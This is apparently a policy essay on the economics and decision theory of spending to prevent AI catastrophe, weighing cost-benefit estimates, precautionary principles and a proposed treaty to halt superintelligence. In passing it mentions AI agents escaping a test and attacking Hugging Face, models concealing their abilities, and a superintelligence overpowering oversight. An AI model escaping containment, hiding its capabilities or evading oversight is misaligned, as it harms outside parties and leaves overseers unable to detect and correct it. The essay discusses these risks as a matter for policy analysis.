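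Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, according to Mises Daily, whose hostile reviewer thought it absurd to put a price on extinction. The figure is lower than his cost for the deaths of 100 million Americans, even though extinction would kill them too. It comes to about $100,000 for each of the six billion or so people then alive, a seventieth of the $7 million he used for an American. A president who relied on such figures could make the same measure look essential or wasteful by changing the value of a life.

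His accelerator example shows how a very small probability can mislead. By the book's arithmetic, an accelerator in New York State would kill 600 people on average. With six billion people alive, that implies a chance of about 1 in 10 million that the accelerator destroys the world. A columnist for The Harvard Crimson lost sleep over the 600 deaths and asked Harvard's experimental physicists, who unanimously rejected the calculation. One of them, George Brandenburg, did not believe that any accelerator posed such a risk. If he was right, money spent on preventing the accident would have saved nobody. AI is a harder case because its experts disagree about the risk.

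Shulman and Thornley wanted to know whether catastrophe prevention would pass the tests that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17% over a century and about 1.85% over the next decade. They then propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They work out the benefit as follows:

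- If five of the world's nine billion people die, an American has a 5 in 9 chance of being among them, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and officials discount it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

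The measures therefore pass the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley regard these assumptions as conservative. Their best guess is that the measures would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

Most of the money would go on biology, however. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, and the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if global catastrophes were impossible. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The calculation includes no comparable everyday benefit from the AI measures, and the package could be worth its cost even if they achieved nothing. A minister should therefore assess the AI measures separately. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, spending $10 billion on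 AI would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000.

The economist Charles Jones dealt with AI alone, and his answer was much larger. During the pandemic, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, the country's yearly output, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He then builds a model in which people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on lowering a one-off risk of extinction. At the best level of spending, *s*, as a share of income,

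*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of income to reduce the risk.

Jones's full model makes more assumptions. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, money can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level averaged 8.1%. In 33.1% of them it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% over ten years and everything else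 stays at the baseline. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of extinction from AI, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is only about 0.05% per decade.

The baseline result, that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years, does not fit its own assumptions. If spending a year's GDP cuts risk by 0.25 percentage points, that cut is worth $25,000 a person at $10 million per life, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person. Even if every dollar did as much good as the first ones, a year's GDP would buy only about $35,000 of safety a person. The formula in the March 2025 version counts the safety gained from ten years of spending, but it appears to count the consumption people give up in only one of those years. With all ten years counted, the best level of spending in the baseline falls to zero.

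Jones published the work as a book chapter and still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. This could be right, but with the full cost counted, the spending would have to reduce risk by more than his baseline assumes. He told Gilson (2026) of Stanford's business school that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large figure. They find that even if the risk of an AI catastrophe were about 1%, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But this figure assumes that the payment eliminates the risk, and no available policy guarantees that.

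These economists also assume that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and others never ask what incentives such a system would have to help or harm humans. A system that depended on human engineers for its electricity, for example, would have a reason to keep them alive, at least until it could replace them. If the objection is right, a loss of control is less likely to lead to extinction. The objection applies less to smaller disasters, since a system that needed engineers could still wreck a hospital network.

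### Whether the argument depends on future generations

Some philosophers think extinction is so bad mainly because it would prevent trillions of people from ever living. Many voters reject this view, and a government that fully accepted it might have to take extraordinary measures. Shulman and Thornley give the example of cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. They think no democracy would keep such a policy for long.

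Their calculation does not depend on counting people not yet born. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and that share of the $646 billion benefit, about $517 billion, exceeds the $400 billion cost. Posner's plague calculation counts only the plague's immediate victims.

Jones gives future generations no value in his baseline and presents the results as a purely selfish case for spending. That case is weaker once the full ten years of costs are counted, because the best level of spending is then zero. Including one future generation the size of today's population raises it to about 5% of GDP. So the case for a programme costing several percent of GDP may depend heavily on counting future people, but a $10 billion programme can be justified without them if it works even slightly.

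Those who count future people must decide how much to discount their lives. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, a standard rate for money, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all eight billion people alive today. That is a good reason not to apply such a rate to lives over centuries. The choice of rate matters less for an emergency plan that would protect people within ten years.

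### Fat tails and infinite losses

Expected loss can also be infinite. Suppose a disaster costs $1 trillion with probability 1/2, $2 trillion with probability 1/4, $4 trillion with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds half a trillion dollars to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the probabilities were instead 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, they would fall faster, and the total would be only $1.5 trillion. A distribution has a fat tail when the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall slowly, as in the first case.

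The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance can itself make the tail of a probability distribution fatter. If scientists knew exactly how widely the possible outcomes were spread, they could give extreme ones tiny probabilities. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, and averaging over all the spreads that fit the data makes extreme outcomes much more probable. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) shows that the tail stays fat even as scientists learn from new evidence. His "dismal theorem" combines this result with the assumption that each further loss hurts more, without limit, as people approach destitution. The expected loss then has no upper bound, so society should apparently give up almost everything to reduce the risk.

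Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters but replies that the theorem holds only under conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. The tail must be fat and the possible losses unlimited. If the most a society can lose is finite, its expected loss is also finite, because it cannot exceed that maximum.

This reply works well for AI if one counts only people alive today. Extinction is the worst possible outcome for them, and the worked example gives a figure for that loss. A minister who accepts that figure can multiply it by a probability as usual. For someone who places unlimited value on the future, the loss has no upper limit. If AI, asteroids and engineered viruses all have infinite expected losses, that person also cannot use the calculation to decide which to deal with first.

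Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind the theorem than about its technicalities. The relevant idea here is that when a few extreme outcomes make up most of the expected loss, officials who leave them out because they are hard to estimate may miss most of the problem.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A stranger stops a finance minister in the street and asks for $100. If she refuses, he says, he will use a secret machine to kill a trillion people on other planets. She thinks he is almost certainly lying. But unless she puts the chance that he is telling the truth below one in a trillion, the expected loss from refusing is at least one death, and preventing that is worth more than $100. If she puts the chance lower, the stranger can raise the number of victims. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that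 even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet.

A decision rule is fanatical if it ranks any chance of a large enough gain, however tiny the chance, above a modest certain gain. Maximising expected value is fanatical when there is no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be. Critics of spending on extinction risk often say such spending involves the same mistake as paying the stranger.

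The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes that people should ignore probabilities below some very low threshold. The minister can then keep her $100. But Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, has shown that rejecting it creates problems. Imagine a series of options, each with a 1% lower chance of success than the one before but ten times as many lives saved. Each step looks like an improvement, but after 4,000 steps the chance of success is far below one in a trillion. Someone who prefers the first option to the last must either reject one of the steps, even though it multiplies the lives saved by ten and barely changes the odds, or be inconsistent, preferring each option to the one before but not the last to the first.

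Another problem with a threshold is that the result depends on how officials divide up the work. A government might be considering a thousand safety measures, and each one's chance of preventing a disaster might be just below the threshold. If officials assess the measures one at a time, they will reject them all, even though together the measures might have a substantial effect.

Neither Monton's proposal nor the worry about fanaticism applies to a 1% chance of catastrophe. A rule that ignored 1% risks would also ignore the 1 in 300 chance of a house fire, and so would justify abolishing fire brigades. A more careful critic might consider the chance that a particular measure prevents the catastrophe. If the risk is 1% and a testing laboratory removes a thousandth of it, that chance is 1 in 100,000. Road engineers routinely spend money to reduce risks that small. Monton's proposal would be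 relevant to a grant with a one in a trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

The mugging still shows why it matters where a probability comes from. The only evidence for the stranger's threat is his word. An adviser who writes down 1% because anything lower feels reckless is like the forecaster who never goes below 1%, and the true figure could be one in a billion. She should be able to point to something that would be different if the risk were that small. The escape of OpenAI's agents is evidence of this kind for misalignment, but much weaker evidence for extinction.

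### When a high risk lowers the value of prevention

The philosopher David Thorstad grants the high estimates but raises a different objection. In *High risk, low reward* he begins with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If a government reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Those who survive can expect a future worth *v*/*r*, since a higher risk means fewer centuries before extinction. The expected gain is the product of the two, *fv*, which does not depend on *r*.

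Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, because the larger reduction protects a future that is expected to be shorter. The benefit can never exceed the value of one century. If later centuries are better than this one, prevention is worth more, but a high risk then reduces its value even more. The main way to avoid these conclusions is to suppose that humanity will be almost safe after a few dangerous centuries. Thorstad does not find the arguments for this convincing. Settling other planets, for example, would help against asteroids, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to control all of Earth.

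Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to the most extravagant estimates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion years of human life on Earth, containing 10^16 future people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would then save 100 million lives on average. Thorstad replies that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries, each with its own risk of extinction. Lowering the chance of extinction over the whole period by one in 100 million requires at least a one in 100 million chance of surviving it, and even that requires a risk below about two in a million per century.

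*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either way about whether humans will survive a billion years. If he is right, the long future has a reasonable chance of happening, and the case for protecting it need not rest on tiny probabilities. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know that extinction risk will stay high forever, but it does not show that today's governments can do much about risks a million years from now.

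Thorstad says that his arguments do little to challenge measures that people alive today would find worth the cost. A government that saves its citizens from a catastrophe in 2030 has still saved them if another catastrophe later kills their great-grandchildren. Some of those citizens would have died from other dangers anyway, but over a decade this reduces the benefit only slightly. A cap of one century's value would hardly constrain a finance ministry, because 1% of the value of a century of human life would still justify a very large budget.

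### Passing the test and getting the money

A measure can also be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of money. If vaccinating children saves more lives than an AI safety measure for the same price, a health minister who funds both from one budget should buy the vaccines first. The usual expected-loss argument shows only that the AI measure is better than spending nothing.

Officials need to assess possible catastrophes together, rather than assess each one separately and add up the results. The American Economic Association describes research on a country facing several disasters at once, in which removing one changes what the country should pay to remove the others. In the Association's example, people whose government has already protected them from climate change are willing to pay somewhat less for a defence against asteroids.

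Even for a single danger, the right budget is usually well below the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2002 result from computer security by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, they found that a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects, because the last bits of protection cost the most. A 1 in 10,000 risk of losing the whole United States is an expected loss of $340 billion, but if the same limit applied, the budget could not exceed about $125 billion. AI may not meet the assumptions, but the comparison at least shows why a frightening total is no guide to how much a department can usefully spend.

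### Whether the measures work

Much of the debate is about the size and probability of the loss, and far less is about whether governments can lower the risk. If they can't, the expected benefit of trying is zero, however many lives are at stake. Shulman and Thornley estimate that their measures would lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, but say they lack the space to defend this figure fully. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This helps explain the figure but is not evidence for it. Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk is also a guess, though he varies it widely.

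Estimates of effectiveness are very uncertain. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* puts the yearly cost of reducing the probability of human extinction by 0.01% between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion. If this means an absolute cut of 1 in 10,000, it is worth $340 billion in the worked example. That is about 300 times the low cost estimate, but about $3 trillion a year less than the high one.

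The Delphi panel offers some support, since its estimate for misalignment was eight percentage points lower with pragmatic precautions. If that estimate is right, the reduction is worth about $800 billion for a catastrophe that kills a million people, valued at the American rate, and $8 billion for one that causes a $100 billion financial loss. But Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, and nobody has checked them against real-world frequencies. The panel was also less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, one of five risks that it gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with precautions.

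Some measures might make matters worse. A safety technique that makes AI agents more reliable could lead companies to give them more important jobs before anyone understands their goals. A national slowdown could let a less careful country take the lead. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster economic growth may be best, because the world would get through its most dangerous period sooner and could afford more protection. Leigh, by contrast, would slow or closely scrutinise the use of AI systems to build better ones. They can't both be right about the same policy, and enormous stakes make a leader's wrong choice more harmful.

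The size of the stakes also makes it hard to tell good measures from useless ones. In the worked example, a $100 million programme pays for itself if it cuts the risk by at least 1 in 34 million, an effect too small for any experiment to detect. A competent testing laboratory would probably meet that threshold, but so might a useless committee if its members claimed a 1 in 34 million chance of noticing something important. A minister who uses only this test will have to fund nearly every proposal she receives.

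She would do better to ask how the measure is supposed to work and test the steps she can. Officials can rehearse the response to the attack on Hugging Face and count the failures. They can check whether a proposed monitoring system would have alerted OpenAI's staff, and how quickly, and whether an emergency team could have reached the right people at both companies and cut the agents off. A system that can't detect seven hundred agents attacking another company is unlikely to stop anything worse, though a good result wouldn't show how much the measure lowers the chance of extinction.

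## Precaution and choice without probabilities

A government needs a probability to calculate an expected loss, and experts cannot agree on one for a misalignment catastrophe. A minister may therefore want a way to choose without one. One candidate is the precautionary principle, which West German lawmakers adopted in the 1970s to protect forests and seas. Decision theorists offer other rules, which compare options by how badly each could turn out.

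### Weak and strong precaution

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up precaution as "better safe than sorry" and gives asbestos as an example of what happens without it. Regulators disregarded the danger while scientists had no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time scientists had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

Governments adopted a weak version of the principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this wording, a government cannot use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it can still reject a measure as too expensive, so a prime minister could accept the wording for AI and do very little.

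About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a much stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Applied to AI, it would require a company to show that its next model was safe before going ahead. Although he invests in AI companies, Chatonsky (2026) takes a similar view of misalignment in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* He argues that the burden of proof should lie with "the people saying everything is fine".

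The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence either way. Nobody can yet prove that an advanced AI system will always accept correction, so a regulator who demanded such proof would in effect ban the technology. Chatonsky proposes a much milder measure, a UN-sponsored scientific panel on AI that would report perhaps every six months.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle but defends a narrower one. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that governments should take precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He says that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and that politicians may delay when the burdens are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future. Someone who relies on expected-loss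 reasoning can accept both points, since they explain why governments miscalculate. Only Sunstein's remaining reason, that officials sometimes have no probabilities to calculate with, calls for a different rule.

### Three rules and one table

Suppose a government can do nothing, prepare for an AI catastrophe, or halt the development of advanced AI. Preparing means paying for tests, monitoring and an emergency plan, which costs 1 unit and prevents 60 of the 100 units of harm a catastrophe would otherwise cause. Halting gives up 25 units of benefits and prevents the catastrophe. These figures are illustrative.

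| Option | Loss if AI is benign | Loss in a catastrophe | Expected loss at 1% | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 75 |
| Prepare | 1 | 41 | 1.4 | 41 | 16 |
| Halt development | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If the probability of a catastrophe is 1%, preparing has an expected loss of 1.4 (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 41), and doing nothing has an expected loss of 1.0. A government that minimises expected loss will therefore do nothing, though only by a small margin.

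The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses are 100, 41 and 25, so a government that follows maximin will halt development. It would do so even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in a billion, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. If AI is benign, doing nothing is best, so the regrets are 0 for doing nothing, 1 for preparing and 25 for halting. If AI is catastrophic, halting is best, and the regrets are 75, 16 and 0, in the same order. Preparing has the smallest maximum regret, at 16, so a government that follows this rule will prepare.

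Three people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still recommend different policies. A minister who wants an emergency plan and a campaigner who wants a halt may agree about AI but disagree about how to choose a policy.

Under expected loss, preparing becomes better than doing nothing at a fairly low probability of catastrophe. If that probability is *p*, doing nothing has an expected loss of 100*p* and preparing has one of 1 + 40*p*, so preparing is better when *p* is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. It remains the best option until *p* reaches 60%, when halting becomes better.

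In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein (2024) recommends this kind of break-even analysis when officials can set limits on a probability but can't say where it falls between them. If everyone accepts that the risk is between 2% and 30%, the government should prepare, whatever the exact figure. If the range is 0.1% to 5%, the right choice depends on the exact figure, but officials can still work out how much each mistake would lose. Preparing when the risk is 0.1% loses about 0.9 more than necessary, and doing nothing when it is 5% loses 2 more.

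Another approach treats each case as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one. The expected losses are then 50, 21 and 25, so the government should prepare. Sunstein considers this assumption arbitrary, since not knowing the odds is no evidence that they are even. An official who split the benign case into ten benign futures would make a catastrophe look much less likely without having learned anything.

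### Problems with the two rules

Maximin can require large sacrifices for small gains in safety. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the first option yields either 7 or 6 and the second yields either 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

A less obvious flaw of minimax regret is that adding a policy the government would not choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose an adviser proposes a fourth policy, replacing today's AI with a different design, which would lose 30 if AI is benign and 10 in a catastrophe. The largest regret from preparing is now 31, because the new policy would lose 31 less in a catastrophe. The largest regret is 30 for the new policy and 25 for halting, so under this rule the government should switch from preparing to halting.

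People who favour precaution also disagree about which of these rules expresses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether to treat a dying lake with a chemical that might save it or might do nothing, and that would harm animals that drink the water. Under minimax regret, officials should add the chemical, since they would badly regret letting the lake die if they could have saved it. Under maximin they should not, because the worst outcome, a dead lake and harmed animals, can happen only if they add it.

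AI precautions can fail in the same way. Suppose a halt is politically impossible and preparation might turn out to be useless. The worst loss is then 101 for preparing and 100 for doing nothing, so a government that follows maximin will do nothing, which saves the cost of the plan. Minimax regret gives the more sensible answer, to prepare, because the government's largest possible regret is 1 if it prepares and 59 if it does not. But if a halt were still possible, both rules would lead to a halt.

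A government can also give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that dislike of risk is a better basis for precaution than dislike of unknown odds, and that it can support rules that give the worst case more, but not exclusive, attention. If a minister thought the chance of a catastrophe was 1% but weighted it as though it were 2%, doing nothing would score 2.0 and preparing 1.8, so she would prepare. Halting would still be much worse, at 25. This method requires a rough probability, so it helps a cautious minister more than one who has no idea of the odds.

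### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that maximin is reasonable only in special circumstances. Imagine a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet, and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would give up the chance of the extra $50. Gardiner adapts three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds a fourth:

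1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Misalignment at least partly meets the condition that probabilities are missing, since the published estimates rest on judgement. The economist Milton Friedman rejected the idea of missing probabilities, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his Labradors behave around cars, but this does not mean that the dogs know the odds. He also thinks, however, that complete ignorance is rare and that officials can usually set some limits on the probabilities. The more they narrow the range, the less reason they have to use maximin.

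Extinction and a permanent loss of control are clearly unacceptable outcomes. A misaligned system that did $1 billion of damage would meet California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, but the country would recover, so maximin would be a poor guide to preventing it. Maximin also requires that the cautious option guarantee an acceptable outcome, which a halt does only if it stops the dangerous development everywhere.

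The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. According to Sunstein, eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A patient whose disease AI might help to cure cares about those gains. Gardiner argues that climate change meets the condition because the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Nobody knows the cost of stopping AI. The encyclopedia also gives Aldred's different interpretation, that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. Someone who sees extinction this way could support halting AI almost regardless of what is lost, but would also have to accept huge sacrifices to remove any other realistic risk of extinction, however small.

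Whether the threat is realistic depends on which catastrophe a minister has in mind. The philosopher David Resnik, whose version of the principle also appears in the encyclopedia, counts a threat as plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as a precedent or a close analogy. The attack on Hugging Face is a precedent for misaligned agents harming an outside company. The case for extinction relies much more on theory, which sceptics such as Klainerman reject. Using this condition at all is also in some tension with maximin. Dismissing a threat as unrealistic means judging its probability to be very low, and maximin was meant for people who could not make such judgements.

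The four conditions therefore support cheap precautions against misalignment much better than they support a halt. Sunstein worries that limiting the argument to cheap precautions makes it trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of disaster. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because following it would probably reduce people's well-being, though he allows exceptions.

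His later article suggests a more useful test, in which officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they would lose by avoiding it. In the table, a government that prepares instead of doing nothing improves its worst case by 59 and gives up 1 if AI is benign. If it halts instead of preparing, it improves its worst case by another 16 and gives up another 24. A minister can find the first trade attractive and the second doubtful without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

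*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule underlies precaution. It claims, against Gardiner, that a few different practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. On this view, a government would do better to collect precautions that have worked elsewhere than to look for the right rule.

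### Keeping options open

A landowner who fells an ancient forest can't undo it, but if he leaves it standing, he can still fell it later, after a survey has shown whether anything rare lives there. Economists call the value of being able to use what he learns by waiting "option value", and it is separate from the value of the trees themselves. Waiting has no option value if he expects to learn nothing.

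*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) applies this reasoning to regulation. Sunstein argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. For AI, this could mean paying now for monitoring and for the legal power to stop a dangerous system.

The table shows what such an option might be worth. Suppose a government prepares now, receives a reliable warning if a catastrophe is coming, and halts development in time. It loses 1 if AI is benign and 26 if AI is dangerous (1 from preparing and 25 from halting). If the probability that AI is dangerous is 10%, the expected loss is 3.5, compared with 5 if the government prepares and gets no warning, and 25 if it halts immediately. The prospect of a warning also weakens the case for an immediate halt, which has the lowest expected loss only if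 that probability is above 96%, compared with 60% without a warning.

Preparation costs 1 unit, which pays for the option to act when the warning comes. A government could save that money by waiting without preparing, but it might then have nobody watching for the warning and no power to act on it.

Irreversibility also counts against a halt. Companies could resume their work after five years, but the deaths of patients who lacked a drug in the meantime would be permanent. The US government's 2003 guidance to regulators listed delay among their options and acknowledged that waiting for better evidence has drawbacks too. Because halting and continuing could each do irreversible harm, irreversibility alone can't settle the argument. A minister has to compare what each mistake would destroy, and extinction would destroy every later choice.

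### Whether a warning would come in time

In September 2026, before a meeting between the Chinese and American presidents, an opinion article in The Jakarta Post argued that "preparation must precede certainty" when the possible outcomes are systemic and irreversible. Its examples were insurance, pandemic plans and arms-control treaties. The article warned that by the time anyone could confirm that AI had become a genuinely independent intelligence, finance, defence and health care would depend on it so heavily that switching it off would be "a civilizational rupture". It also warned that AI models might conceal what they could do.

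The article's general principle is hard to dispute, since nobody can insure a house that has already burned down. But it does not tell a government how much to spend, whereas homeowners can compare the premium with the value of the house. A government also does not need certainty before it acts. The attack on Hugging Face was a useful warning that agents could escape a test, even though it did not prove that AI had become an independent intelligence. The warning came only after the agents had done some harm, but the harm was small enough for people to learn from it.

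The worry about dependence is more serious. In the table, halting after a warning prevents 40 units of harm, so it makes sense only if the halt itself causes less harm than that. Suppose growing reliance on AI raises the harm a halt causes from 25 units to 50. Even a perfectly reliable warning would then not justify halting, because the halt would do more harm than the catastrophe. This is a good reason to keep hospitals and banks able to work without AI, so that switching it off does less harm.

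If AI systems hid their abilities well enough, there might be no warning at all. Waiting would then have no value, and a halt would become more attractive. The best choice in the table would still be the same at low probabilities, because preparing has a lower expected loss than an immediate halt at any probability below 60%, even with no chance of a warning. The lack of warning would matter more to someone who thought a catastrophe much worse than 100 units.

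### Whether precaution forbids everything

In a column about Donald Trump's response to AI for the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, Botero writes that one would think a 1% risk that AI destroys humanity would be enough to stop everything. A rough calculation gives this some support. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 1% chance of losing every American is an expected loss of $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

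But the remark supports a halt only if no less burdensome measure would be enough. In the table, halting at a 1% risk has a lower expected loss than doing nothing if the catastrophe would cause a loss of more than 2,500 units. If the government could prepare instead, and preparation still prevented 60% of the harm, halting would have the lower expected loss only if the catastrophe's loss exceeded 6,000 units, or 240 times the loss from the halt. Someone who thinks extinction is that bad can consistently agree with Botero, as long as the halt would remove the risk.

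Sunstein has criticised a similar rule, the "One Percent Doctrine" associated with the former US vice-president Dick Cheney. In a passage quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he imagines a government that forbids anything with a 1% chance of causing significant harm. He expects paralysis, because the rule would forbid so many actions and perhaps even doing nothing. Botero's rule is narrower, since far fewer actions have a 1% chance of destroying humanity.

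The main objection to strong precaution is that it rules out every option. Sunstein has made this objection for over twenty years, and in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) he says that the strong version should be rejected "because it leads in no directions at all". Releasing a powerful AI system might cause a catastrophe, so strong precaution forbids it. But a ban might delay a cure for cancer or let a hostile country take the lead, and nobody can prove that it would do neither, so strong precaution forbids the ban too. Intermediate regulation has its own risks, so it is also forbidden.

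The objection also applies to a government that follows maximin for one danger after another. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, together with many serious but lesser hazards, some of which are 90% likely. If it spends whatever it takes to remove one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that will almost certainly occur. A government would make this kind of mistake if it spent its hospital budget on preventing an AI catastrophe.

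The weak version of the principle escapes the objection because it only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction and asks for cost-effective measures. A principle limited to catastrophes also forbids much less, since a delayed medicine is a grave loss but does not threaten everyone's survival. This limit helps less if the ban could itself cause a catastrophe, such as a war with a country that refused to stop. A minister would then have to judge which catastrophe was more realistic, so she could not avoid thinking about probabilities altogether.

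The best reply to the objection that precaution is paralysing is to choose precautions that carry few risks themselves. According to the encyclopedia, Chisholm and Clarke recommend "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if they fail at their main task. For instance, a hospital that can run without its computers is better prepared for both an ordinary cyberattack and a misaligned AI system. However, such a policy would do little to stop a superintelligent system determined to cause harm.

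In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster. His 2024 article goes further and defends strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He names AI as an example and accepts that society may end up taking too many precautions.

When a rival has the lead, a halt in one country may not prevent the catastrophe. If the rival builds the dangerous system anyway, the country that halted could lose 25 units in benefits and another 100 in the catastrophe, for a worst loss of 125. A government that followed maximin would then prepare instead of halting. The case for halting under maximin therefore depends on getting other countries to halt too.

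### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose such an agreement. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if developers built it with current techniques. Their draft treaty would ban superintelligence and activities that materially advance towards it, "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". This is strong precaution because uncertainty is a reason to stop.

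Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used the proposal to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a choice about AI well enough to make it. They had tried the method in more detail on a fictional robotics company, and they only sketched how it would apply to the treaty. They divided the book's argument into four claims, all of which must be true:

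- developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques;
- systems made this way will not be aligned with human survival;
- a misaligned superintelligence will overpower human oversight;
- the first lethal failure will be final and will come without a usable warning.

An argument of this form can be much weaker than any of its claims. If a leader gives each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. If she gives each a 30% chance, it is about 0.8%. She has to choose these numbers herself, but the method at least shows her which claim she doubts most.

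Even if all four claims are true, they do not justify the treaty unless it is also the best way to prevent the catastrophe and leaders must enact it now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues for these two points much less fully. They also note that the book's framing leaves out what one nation could do alone, different training techniques that might produce safer AI, and catastrophes caused by systems less capable than a superintelligence.

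They then say that if nations refuse the treaty and the book is right, humanity dies out. If the book is wrong, nations that sign may lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and fall behind any country that stays outside. In principle, a nation that signs can withdraw and one that refuses can sign later, but if there is no usable warning, a government could miss its last chance to sign without knowing it.

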